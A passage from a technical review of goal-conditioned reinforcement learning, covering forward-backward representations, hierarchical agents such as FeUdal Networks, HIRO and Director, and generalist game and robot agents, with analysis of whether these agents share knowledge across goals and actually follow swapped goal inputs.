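Touati and Ollivier gave only example trajectories for the two kinds of request, reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places and reaching the nearer of two targets. They measured success rates for reaching single targets. With enough numbers in the task vector, the agent matched a network trained specifically to reach goals, both with a simulated robot arm and in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. About 100 numbers were enough for *Ms. Pac-Man*, despite the game's huge number of possible screens. In a four-room maze, an agent with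 only 25 numbers in its task vector often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it.

### How good are the policies?

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of choosing features for successor features, using 13 tasks in a maze and on three simulated robots. All the methods except one, which needed its own recordings, learned from the same recordings without rewards. For the robots, the researchers then supplied 10,000 states labelled with the reward, and the program used these to calculate a task vector. For the maze, they supplied the goal. The networks did not change after that.

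The benchmark was TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately for each task on the same recordings with rewards attached. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of TD3's score, and 85% with the most suitable set of recordings. *Laplacian features* came second with 74%. These features change as little as possible from one step to the next while remaining distinct from each other. Every other choice did badly on at least some tasks.

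In the maze, the agent's coordinates, *x* and *y*, describe its position perfectly but make poor features for setting goals. A reward that is a weighted sum of *x* and *y* always increases in one direction, so it can express "go as far north-east as possible" but not "go to this spot". By contrast, Touati and colleagues show that on a ring of any number of cells, two features are enough to reach every cell. If each cell's features are the cosine and sine of its angle, using the goal's cosine and sine as weights gives a reward that is highest at the goal and falls off on either side.

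An average of 81% is impressive for an agent that never trained on any of the tasks, but that percentage is relative to TD3's performance when trained on the same data. On the four-legged robot, one set of recordings was so limited that TD3 itself did badly. All the environments were deterministic.

The ranking of methods is less certain than the paper suggests. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) reimplemented all the methods because papers using the same benchmarks had reported inconsistent results. In their experiments, at least one earlier method scored higher than forward-backward representations in eight of ten domains, though the method varied and some differences were small.

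### Humanoid bodies

Researchers now call such agents *behavioural foundation models*. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated humanoid. A user can specify a task as a pose to reach, a movement to imitate or a reward function, and the model performs it without further training. The paper reports state-of-the-art performance across a variety of tasks and describes the model as the first of its kind for a complex humanoid.

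Meta Motivo combines forward-backward representations with recordings of human movement. A second network scores how closely the agent's movements resemble the recordings, and the agent learns to keep that score high. This produces more human-like movement than maximising reward alone, but it also narrows the range of usable goals. Meta Motivo performs poorly on tasks far from its recordings, including movements on the ground, and it sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. It senses only its own body, so it can't navigate around obstacles or handle objects. Its task vector can represent many rewards for body movement, but none that depend on anything outside the body.

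*BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same algorithm for humanoid control and adds adaptation from a small amount of experience. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) cites other work that uses these models to imitate a few expert demonstrations or adjust quickly to a new task. If the adjustment changes only the task vector, the agent is searching for a better description of its goal while its knowledge of how to move stays fixed. If it also changes the network's weights, success is weaker evidence that the original model already had the necessary knowledge.

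### Rewards that the task vector leaves out

A task vector contains a limited number of numbers, and a reward function can assign a different value to every state. Some rewards must therefore share a vector. Suppose *B* in the five-cell corridor has learned just one number per cell:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the data cover the cells equally, a reward of 1 at cell 5 gives *z* = 2/5 = 0.4. A reward of 1 at cell 4 gives 0.2, the same as a reward of 0.5 at cell 5, so the agent also goes to cell 5. A reward of 1 at both ends gives (−2 + 2)/5 = 0, and a reward at cell 3 also gives 0, so the agent can't distinguish either from no reward. Touati and Ollivier state the general rule that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with *B* as zero.

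Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact solution requires at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. That is 36 for the nine-square grid and infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer numbers, the error in the estimated values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. We can infer little from this worst case about the rewards people are likely to choose. Touati and Ollivier expect a short vector to preserve rewards that vary smoothly over long distances and to blur fine local detail, as happened with the agent that stopped beside its goal. A short vector would therefore be less accurate for goals that depend on a small detail, such as stopping just short of an edge.

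Using more numbers in the representation helps, and so does restricting what the goals can depend on. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, Touati and Ollivier gave *B* only the player's position. A user can then specify any reward that depends only on position, however complicated, but not a reward for eating a particular kind of pellet, unless position alone determines it. With successor features, the program finds the weights by fitting the features to samples of the reward, so a user can at least check for the problem. A poor fit means that the agent will pursue a different reward from the one the user specified.

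The data impose another limit. If a disaster appears once in a million recorded states, a sample of 10,000 will omit it about 99% of the time, and then a penalty for it will have no effect on the task vector. A designer who knows about the disaster can subtract its embedding from the task vector, but the networks, like a world model, will still be unreliable in situations that the data hardly cover.

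### What the policies have in common

Successor features describe the environment under a particular policy. If someone locks a door in the corridor, they change even several cells away, as do the values in a universal value function, whereas a model of the one-step dynamics changes only at the door. Successor features also change if the agent adopts a new policy while the environment stays the same. The weights are cleanly separate from the successor features, which combine the environment's dynamics with the agent's past behaviour.

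An exact successor representation contains the dynamics. In the corridor, an agent that walks right from cell 2 makes 1, 0.9 and 0.81 discounted visits to cells 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting 0.9 times these visits from the visits for cell 1 leaves one visit to cell 2, which is where the first step from cell 1 leads. The same subtraction recovers the outcome of every action if the representation includes every action and state. A shorter list of features, such as an expected four apples and one key, generally loses this information, including where the walls are.

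Forward-backward representations share more between goals, because *B* never receives the task vector *z*. When Touati and Ollivier plotted the embeddings for a maze, states on opposite sides of a wall were far apart in both *B* and *F*, so *B* had learned some of the layout, and that information is available for every goal. *F*, however, makes separate predictions for each *z*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a standard network for *F* in which one part processes the state and action, another processes the state and *z*, and a third combines their outputs. The goal therefore mixes with the state early in the network, and nothing in this design prevents *F* from predicting a wall's effect correctly for one goal and wrongly for another.

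Zheng and colleagues identify another difficulty, which is that *F* has to predict the results of a policy that *F* itself defines. Both therefore keep changing during training, and the usual proof of convergence does not apply. In an environment with only three states, *F* had not reached an exact solution after 100,000 training steps. The remaining errors were small, so this is a sign of imperfect convergence rather than bad behaviour.

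Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, removes the task vector from *F* and predicts only what the recorded behaviour would lead to. It scored about 1.4 times as high as the original on average over the ten domains (the paper's abstract gives the gain as 24%), with the largest gain on the four-legged robot, from 246 to 645. The same predictions serve every goal, and the goal is used only to compare actions or, if actions are continuous, in a separate policy network. But the predictions assume that the agent will return to the recorded behaviour after its next action. The method improves on that behaviour by one step, which may not be enough for a goal that requires a long series of unfamiliar choices.

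*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) brings the features closer to pure dynamics by training them to predict the next latent state, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming too alike. It finds them competitive with features learned from long-run state visits. The agent still learns successor features on top of them, and these depend on its policies. All of this knowledge is also specific to one environment, although *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) cites an extension of forward-backward representations to environments whose dynamics change.

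## Does a learned subgoal work as a goal input between two parts of an agent?

In the agents described so far, the goal comes from outside, as a target state, a return, a reward function or a task vector. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* splits the agent into levels. In some designs, a high-level policy, the manager, chooses a subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy, the worker, chooses actions based on that subgoal and the observation. The worker is therefore a goal-conditioned policy whose goal input comes from inside the agent. Changing the subgoal between manager and worker is an internal swap test, and the design already specifies where to make the change.

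### Feudal reinforcement learning

In 1993, Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, described a hierarchy of managers for finding a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four smaller areas, and so on down to single squares. Every area has its own manager, and the agent moves as follows:

1. The top manager has only one command, which is to search for the goal.
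2. The manager of the agent's current area at the next level receives that command. It chooses a command for the level below, which is either to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area or to search within the present one.
3. Each lower level does the same, until the lowest moves the agent by one square.
4. When the agent changes area, control returns to the manager at that level, which rewards the level below if it carried out the command.

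Two rules separate the levels. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards obedience whether or not the command was a good one. A worker that disobeys earns nothing, even if it happens to find the overall goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to follow commands before the agent has ever reached the goal. Under *information hiding*, each level receives only the command from directly above it, and managers see the maze only in as much detail as their commands require.

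In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal agent started out slower than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted time on impossible commands, but then learned much faster. The same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The agent was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels could still navigate the maze. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune the learning settings, and they advise caution in interpreting the comparison.

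The lower levels can use what they learn for many goals, even though they don't learn a map. Each manager stores separate values for each command, so what it learns about a barrier when moving north doesn't carry over to moving east. But the four movement commands mean the same thing wherever the goal is, so a few routines in each area can help the agent reach any of the 1,024 squares.

### FeUdal Networks

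Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a neural network with one manager and one worker. Its subgoals are directions in a latent space that the network learns:

1. A shared network processes the screen, and the manager turns the result into a latent state, *s*.
2. The manager outputs a direction in that space, *g*.
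3. The program adds up the most recent directions and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, giving a list of 16 numbers, *w*.
4. The worker produces 16 numbers for each action from the screen and its own memory. The dot product of these with *w* is the action's score, and higher scores make an action more likely.

The third step has no bias term, a constant that a network layer normally adds to its output. With a bias, training could shrink the matrix to zero and leave *w* equal to the constant, and the worker would then act the same way whatever the subgoal. Without one, a matrix of zeros gives every action a score of 0, so the worker could ignore the manager only by acting at random. Because there is no bias, reversing the summed directions also reverses the ranking of the actions, so scores of 2 for left and −1 for right become −2 and 1.

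This guarantee is weaker than it looks. If all the directions that the manager actually sends have something in common, the matrix could pass on only the common part, and *w* would hardly vary. Nor does a subgoal that affects the worker's actions necessarily make the worker pursue it. That depends on the training rule, which rewards the worker for moving the latent state in the requested direction:

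worker's extra reward = average over the last *c* steps of cos(*s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋ᵢ, *g*ₜ₋ᵢ)

Here *c* is 10, *i* runs from 1 to *c*, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. The manager learns from the task's reward. If the next ten steps go better than expected, training turns the manager's subgoal towards the direction in which the latent state moved, and otherwise away from it.

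In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the hierarchical agent solved the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. A standard recurrent network needed more than 300 million steps to solve that room, then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. But the standard network did better in *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*.

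Vezhnevets and colleagues broke the rule of reward hiding by giving the worker the task's reward as well as the reward for following subgoals. A worker trained only on the subgoal reward performed worse. But a worker that receives the task's reward can learn the task independently of the manager, so a new manager might not fully redirect it.

### HIRO

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, whose subgoals are desired changes in the agent's observed state. For a simulated four-legged robot, a subgoal specifies how far the body should move and how the position of each limb should change. The worker's reward is the negative of its distance from the requested state, and it receives no reward for the task.

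Between the manager's decisions, a fixed formula keeps the target in the same place:

next subgoal = current state + current subgoal − next state

A robot at position 2 with a subgoal of +3 is heading for position 5. After it moves to position 3, the subgoal becomes +2.

HIRO trains the manager on old experience, which can become misleading as the worker improves. Suppose that early in training the manager requested +3 and the clumsy worker moved only 1. A more skilled worker would now move 3, so the manager would learn the wrong effect of that request. HIRO therefore relabels the record with whichever of ten candidate subgoals makes the current worker most likely to have taken the recorded actions. The candidates are the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In this example, the chosen subgoal would probably be close to +1. Hindsight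 relabelling doesn't consider what the current worker would do. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that HIRO's approach worked better than hindsight relabelling in a U-shaped maze.

Within 10 million steps, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block aside, and 66% at one that required pushing a block into a gap and walking across it. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress, and neither did a version that used the main ideas of FeUdal Networks, which Nachum and colleagues had to reimplement because no official code was available. Changing only the form of the subgoals, from observed states to learned representations, reduced success on all three tasks to zero. Nachum and colleagues attribute this to early training, when subgoals expressed as observed states already give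 the worker a useful reward.

### Director

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, used learned subgoals successfully in an agent called Director, which has the same kind of world model as the Dreamer agents. The model represents each situation as a latent state of 1,024 numbers, too many for a manager to choose one by one. Director therefore works as follows:

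1. An *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, turns each latent state into a code of eight symbols. Each symbol has eight possible values, which allows about 17 million codes.
2. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a code.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the code back into a latent state.
4. The worker receives this state as its goal, and its reward depends only on how closely the agent's latent state matches it.

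Director's manager learns from the task's reward and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The manager and worker both train on episodes that the world model generates using the current worker, so Director doesn't need HIRO's relabelling.

Director learned to move a simulated four-legged robot to a fixed target in four mazes, using the robot's first-person camera and sensor readings from its body. Dreamer succeeded only in the smallest maze. In another test, the agent had to step on up to six coloured pads in the correct order before it received any reward. Director solved every version, while Plan2Explore, which seeks out situations its model can't predict, failed with six pads. Director also learned many standard control tasks and Atari games with a worker that never received the task's reward. Adding that reward raised its performance to Dreamer's level, so the subgoals had left out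 some useful detail.

### Collapsed options and drifting subgoals

A manager can also choose from a small set of *options*, separate low-level policies that each run until a stopping rule ends them. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two ways this design fails if the options learn only from the task's reward. In one, a single option learns the whole task and the manager's choice stops mattering. In the other, the manager switches options at every step, so each option amounts to a single action. Either way, the agent still has two levels, but only one learns to solve the task. Researchers usually prevent this by adding terms to the training objective that favour using several options and running each for a reasonable time.

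Subgoals avoid this collapse if the worker earns a reward for reaching each one, but the behaviour a given subgoal produces can change, as it does in HIRO when the worker improves. Without relabelling, HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks but much worse on the two that involve moving blocks. AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a proof that Q-learning in a feudal hierarchy eventually reaches the correct solution at every level, so a changing worker doesn't necessarily prevent the hierarchy from learning.

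A learned goal space adds a second source of drift, because the numbers that encode a subgoal can come to represent a different state. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, note that this can slow or destabilise the worker's training. Director limits the problem by giving its worker the decoded state instead of these numbers, so the worker's goal hardly changes if the autoencoder starts to encode the same state differently.

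### Where the gains come from

A hierarchy may perform well because of the experience it collects, rather than because dividing the agent in two helps it organise what it knows. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Alongside the hierarchical agent HIRO, they trained an ordinary agent without levels, which drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. When its training also added up rewards over three steps at a time, this agent matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. The same kind of agent made almost no progress when it used only its own experience.

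"Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?" attributes most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration. A robot that moves toward one place after another covers far more ground than one that moves its joints at random. To confirm this, the researchers trained two ordinary agents, one on the task and one on reaching random places, and switched between them while collecting experience. The pair matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, even though no manager sent subgoals to a worker.

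HIQL, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns only from recordings, so exploration can't explain its performance. It learns a single value function, *V*(*s*, *g*), and then trains two policies from it. The manager receives the final goal and chooses a nearby subgoal, and the worker receives only the subgoal. According to Zhou and Kao, the purpose is to make small differences in value easier to detect. In a long corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, a step from 50 cells away to 49 raises the value by only 0.0006, which a network's errors could easily hide. Moving to a subgoal ten cells ahead raises it by 0.0096. If the worker is three cells from its subgoal, one step closer raises the value for that subgoal by 0.081.

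Zhou and Kao found a further reason, which is that the worker has better examples to learn from, because recorded actions are usually better suited to reaching a place the agent visited soon afterwards than a distant goal. Zhou and Kao then trained a single policy to imitate a subgoal-following worker, using subgoals from the recordings and giving more weight to those that made more progress towards the final goal. The resulting agent, SAW, receives only the final goal and uses no subgoals when it acts.

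| Task | One policy, standard training | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16% | 91% | 90% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm with drawers and buttons | 42% | 38% | 63% |

SAW was no more than three percentage points behind HIQL on any of the 20 sets of recordings. Subgoals were useful during training, but the finished agent did not need to pass them between two parts.

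### Keeping the worker and changing the task

Performance on one task doesn't show whether the worker would be useful for another, and Nachum and colleagues say their 2019 study did not evaluate this kind of transfer. The HIRO experiments include a more direct test. In one version of HIRO, the worker trained on random subgoals for 2 million steps. The researchers then froze it and trained a manager on each task, so the worker had learned nothing about the task beforehand. This version beat standard HIRO in Ant Gather, where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, but did worse on the three harder tasks. According to the researchers, those tasks require different low-level behaviour at different stages, which the worker can learn only if it keeps training.

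The results for SNN4HRL, an earlier method that also freezes its worker before training a manager, support the same conclusion. In the HIRO comparison, it scored 1.92 in Ant Gather, against HIRO's 3.02, but succeeded in at most 2% of attempts at the other three tasks. A worker can therefore work with a new manager when the new task requires movements it was trained on, but it may lack the skills that other tasks require.

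Vezhnevets and colleagues tried to transfer an agent to different low-level controls. They took an Atari agent that repeated each chosen action four times and continued its training with a new choice at every step. It learned faster than agents that started from scratch. Transfer helped it in every game they tried, but helped the standard network only in *Ms. Pac-Man*. They suggest that a manager could in principle move between robots with different bodies. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because they transferred the worker along with the manager and then trained both.

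Some hierarchies give the worker the final goal. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) gives it to both the policy that chooses options and the options themselves. After training on goals in three rooms of a small grid, the agent reached three test goals in the fourth room in close to the fewest possible steps, and did much better than an agent without a hierarchy. The agent generalised well to new goals, though the test was very small. But an option that receives the final goal could behave differently for each one, so the result doesn't show that the options are skills that any manager could use.

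### Reading and setting subgoals

A person can easily inspect an agent by looking at its subgoals if their meaning is clear. Director's world model can turn each subgoal into an image. In a maze, the images showed a purple wall, then the target object, then the wall behind it. In *Crafter*, a survival game, they showed an inventory containing more wood and stone. Hafner and colleagues suggest that someone could use such images to investigate failures or, in some situations, to intervene.

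However, the images can be uninformative. In *Pong*, the manager's subgoal was a higher score, which the worker achieved by outplaying its opponent. A person could easily read that subgoal but would learn nothing from it about how the agent would win. The worker had learned to play *Pong* by itself, much like the single option that takes over a whole task. For a walking robot, the images show posture but not speed, which the latent state probably also specifies.

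Setting a subgoal is a stronger test than reading one. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded subgoals from a game of *Seaquest*, then gave the worker just one of them for a whole new episode. Different subgoals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. So the subgoal controls the behaviour, but they did not measure how reliably the worker carried out each one. They also had to take the subgoals from the manager, because a person can't easily write down a direction in a learned space. Image goals are easier to supply, and Hafner and colleagues cite LEXA, an agent with no manager that reaches the state shown in an image the user chooses.

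Several robot systems from 2025 pass subgoals in ordinary language, which people can read and write. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot, a vision-language model turns a broad request into short commands, and a vision-language-action model carries them out. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work between two models in a similar way. These commands get their meaning from human language and labelled demonstrations, so their meaning should drift less than that of a learned code. However, the lower-level model may not follow them. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5, a model of this lower-level kind, usually reached for the old object after they changed the instruction. If a higher-level model sent it an unexpected command, someone reading that command would be misled about what the robot was about to do.

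### Which parts of the separation are learned

In all three subgoal designs, the researchers chose to use two policies, and they chose where the subgoal passes between them and what reward teaches the worker to follow it. The agent learned which subgoals to choose and how to reach them. In FeUdal Networks and Director, it also learned the space in which the subgoals are expressed.

Experiments that removed the imposed parts suggest that training doesn't readily replace them. Vezhnevets and colleagues kept their architecture but trained the manager through the worker's actions, with no reward for following subgoals. Performance fell significantly, and they point out that a subgoal trained this way is just an internal variable with no particular meaning. When Nachum and colleagues merged HIRO's two policies into one network with separate outputs, it performed consistently worse. Some sequence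 models do form subgoals without being designed to, but that is a different kind of evidence from results on a channel that designers built.

HIRO's design also separates the subgoal from the rest of the worker only at the input. The worker's networks receive the subgoal along with the observation, as in the concatenated form of universal value functions. The manager can redirect the worker by changing the subgoal, but the design does not require the worker to use the same knowledge of its surroundings for every subgoal.

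## Do generalist game agents share knowledge across goals and obey the goal they are given?

In hierarchical agents, designers decide where a goal passes from one part to another. A generalist agent is usually a single network that learns many games or tasks, and its designers decide mainly how the goal enters it. Such an agent could do well at hundreds of tasks by applying general knowledge to whatever goal it receives, but it could also do so by learning a large collection of separate routines, or by guessing its task from the screen and ignoring the goal input.

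### How the agents receive their goals

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer, with up to 200 million parameters, on 4.1 billion steps of recorded play from 41 Atari games. The recordings came from agents at every stage of learning. Like the original Decision Transformer, it imitates actions labelled with a return. Its input doesn't name the game, so it has to recognise the game from the screen.

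The user doesn't choose the return either. The network estimates how likely each return is, given recent play, and the program then shifts the odds towards high ones:

log weight of *R* = log *P*(*R* | recent play) + 10 × (*R* + 20)/120

Returns run from −20 to 100, and every 12 extra points multiply a return's weight by *e* (about 2.7). If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a return of 10 and 0.1 to a return of 40, this adjustment raises the chance of choosing 40 to about 58%. The agent's goal is therefore always to play the game on the screen well.

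*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) introduced Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. Gato learned to imitate specialist agents on 604 tasks, including Atari games, navigation and robot control, and also trained on text and captioned images. Many of the tasks look alike, so Gato receives a demonstration as a prompt to identify the task. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of the episode, where the outcome is often visible. In tests, the prompt is the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. This prompt shows how to do the task as well as which task to do, so if Gato succeeds after someone swaps the prompt, it may be copying the new demonstration rather than applying its own knowledge to a new goal.

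Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, gave their agent a goal written as a logical formula. The agent plays in XLand, a collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds containing movable objects and other players. A formula lists one or more options, and each option is a set of conditions, such as:

(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow sphere) OR (be near the yellow sphere AND see the opponent)

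At each step, the agent earns a reward of 1 if every condition in at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. It earns 1 when it stands near the yellow sphere and can see its opponent, even if it is holding nothing. The agent receives the formula along with its first-person view, and its network has an attention module dedicated to the goal. It does not receive the reward as an input, so it must work out whether the formula is true. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules for turning objects into other objects, some of them hidden from the player. Its agent, AdA, keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, so it can discover a hidden rule in one trial and use it in the next.

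Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play video games using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and receive their goals as written instructions. The first, from 2024, learned to follow hundreds of short commands such as "Go to the campfire". Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), is a version of the multimodal language model Gemini Flash-Lite, fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing in ten environments. Some players described their own recordings afterwards, which amounts to hindsight relabelling in words. In other sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the instructions caused the actions. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check.

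These designs differ in how much the agent needs its goal input.

| Agent | Goal input | Can one scene call for different goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | A return that the network helps to choose | No, the screen identifies the game |
| Gato | A demonstration | Yes, in some groups of tasks |
| XLand agent and AdA | A logical formula | Yes, worlds and goals combine freely |
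| SIMA 2 | A written instruction | Yes, people proposed several tasks for the same game state |

### What carries over to new games

Lee and colleagues held back five Atari games, then fine-tuned their network on each, using 1% of the available recordings. Their network did better than the other methods they tried. The fairest comparison is between two versions of Conservative Q-Learning that differed mainly in their earlier training. The version first trained on the other 41 games beat the version that started from scratch.

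So something useful carried over, possibly more than the ability to recognise objects on a screen, since networks that had only learned to represent Atari screens improved less than the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. But those networks also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the difference. Every agent needed more training on the new game, and none passed a swap test on a held-out goal.

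The XLand results come closer to showing an agent with a separate, replaceable goal. After training on about 700,000 games, the agent scored some reward, without further training, in every test level that a person can solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. Scoring some reward is an easy standard to meet, and the agent didn't necessarily plan its way to the goal. Stooke and colleagues saw it experiment until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state. In a world with a few movable objects, an agent could satisfy many goal formulas by moving things around and stopping when the formula becomes true. It would need to understand the formula and know how to move and carry things, but it wouldn't need to predict much about the consequences of its actions.

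The agent's skills were also a good starting point for learning new tasks. Its performance on a new task often improved greatly after 100 million steps of practice, which took about 30 minutes, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

The SIMA Team tested its agents in Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which was in their gameplay training. In each game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first agent's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories tested, while the first agent did so in two. Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text about Minecraft. ASKA is a better test of new situations because the public could not play it until June 2024.

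Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to play the games well. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%. The first SIMA agent had gameplay training but no large language model, and it did badly in new games. SIMA 2's results suggest that an agent can combine general knowledge with what it learns from gameplay, although the two SIMA agents differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

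SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay training used only English. When someone sends it pictures of an axe and a tree, it chops down a tree. This shows that different descriptions of a goal can trigger the same skill, but not that the agent uses the same knowledge of the environment for different goals.

### When more tasks get in the way

Training on many tasks can also make an agent worse at each one, which researchers call interference. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of its game scores, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from, but agents that specialised in a single game did better. Gato, trained by Reed and colleagues, matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, while their Atari-only agent did so at 44.

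The gap could have causes other than conflict between tasks. Atari made up just under a fifth of Gato's training mixture, and Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might catch up. Gato scored 75% on the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in small grids, while two systems trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared network.

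A larger network helps only with a suitable training method. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer improved steadily as Lee and colleagues enlarged it from 10 million to 200 million parameters. Conservative Q-Learning did not improve on the training games as its network grew, and larger versions did much worse when fine-tuned on new games.

More recent agents show both gains and losses. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent for games, robots and computer interfaces that picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes in 83% of attempts. It outperformed a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state. SIMA 2, however, lost some of Gemini's other abilities. After both stages of training, it scored 15.4% lower than the original model in competition mathematics, 19.5% lower in science and 8.4% lower in programming. The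 SIMA Team calls these losses minor. They occurred even though the training mixture included some data of the kind originally used to train Gemini, to prevent forgetting.

Interference between Atari games is weak evidence about whether knowledge and goals are separate. *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man* differ in dynamics as well as objectives, so even an agent that separated the two perfectly would have little to share between the games beyond vision and timing. The same problem applies to TD-MPC2 and Newt, because their task input has to identify the environment as well as the goal. XLand is more informative because its physics stays the same while the goal changes.

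### Reading the task off the scene

Suppose that an agent ignores its goal input and guesses its task from the scene, and that completing one task never completes another. Its best possible success rate is then

the average over scenes of the highest *P*(task | scene)

An agent that ignores its goal can still reach a 100% success rate if every scene has only one task. If a scene has ten equally common tasks, the limit is 10%, because the agent can do no better than pick the same task every time. On a benchmark split equally between these two cases, the limit is 55%.

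Only one of LIBERO's four suites has ten tasks that share a scene, so an agent could average 77.5% without reading an instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's proposed repair, the robot model π0 succeeded in 96.2% of trials on one of the other three suites but only 5.4% on the shared-scene suite, much like Lian and colleagues' masked policy.

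In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, another robot model, blank instructions. Its performance on the object suite hardly changed, and they report a large drop only on the suite of long tasks. This is surprising because blank instructions should also ruin performance when ten tasks share a scene, as they did in the other experiments.

Fei and colleagues then changed the object named in the instruction, for instance replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with an instruction to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' later experiments. *LIBERO-PRO* describes a model that reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the experimenters had removed it from the scene. A model could also put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told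 to do both in one instruction. A model with a general ability to combine known skills by following instructions should have found this easy.

SIMA 2 has a similar design to these robot models, and the SIMA Team classes it as a vision-language-action model. Its training data encourage it more strongly to use the instruction. For the reinforcement learning stage, people explored random game states and suggested several tasks that a player could complete from each. Some tasks also carried extra rewards for following instructions. In one demonstration, the agent was told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, reasoned that this meant the red one, and walked there. This is encouraging, but a chosen example doesn't show how often the agent obeys. The success rates don't measure obedience separately either, because the tasks differ in their starting states as well as their instructions.

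### Rewording an instruction does not change the goal

Many robustness tests reword an instruction but keep its meaning. These tests can't distinguish an agent that understands the new wording from one that ignores it.

| Change to the instruction | Agent that follows instructions | Agent that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, new wording | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Blank or meaningless | Has no goal to follow | Carries out the usual task |
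| New goal, same scene | Pursues the new goal | Pursues the old goal |

Rewording the instructions had the second-smallest effect of the seven changes Fei and colleagues tested, but it still lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points across the ten models, and by about 50 points for the original OpenVLA. They attribute the relatively small effect to models ignoring language altogether. That goes too far for some of the models, because rewording would not affect a model that ignored its instructions. Some seem instead to depend on the exact words they learned.

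Later models handle rewording better. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports a 91.2% success rate on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus. The model may understand more ways of expressing a goal, or it may rely more on the scene, and only the test with a new target would show which.

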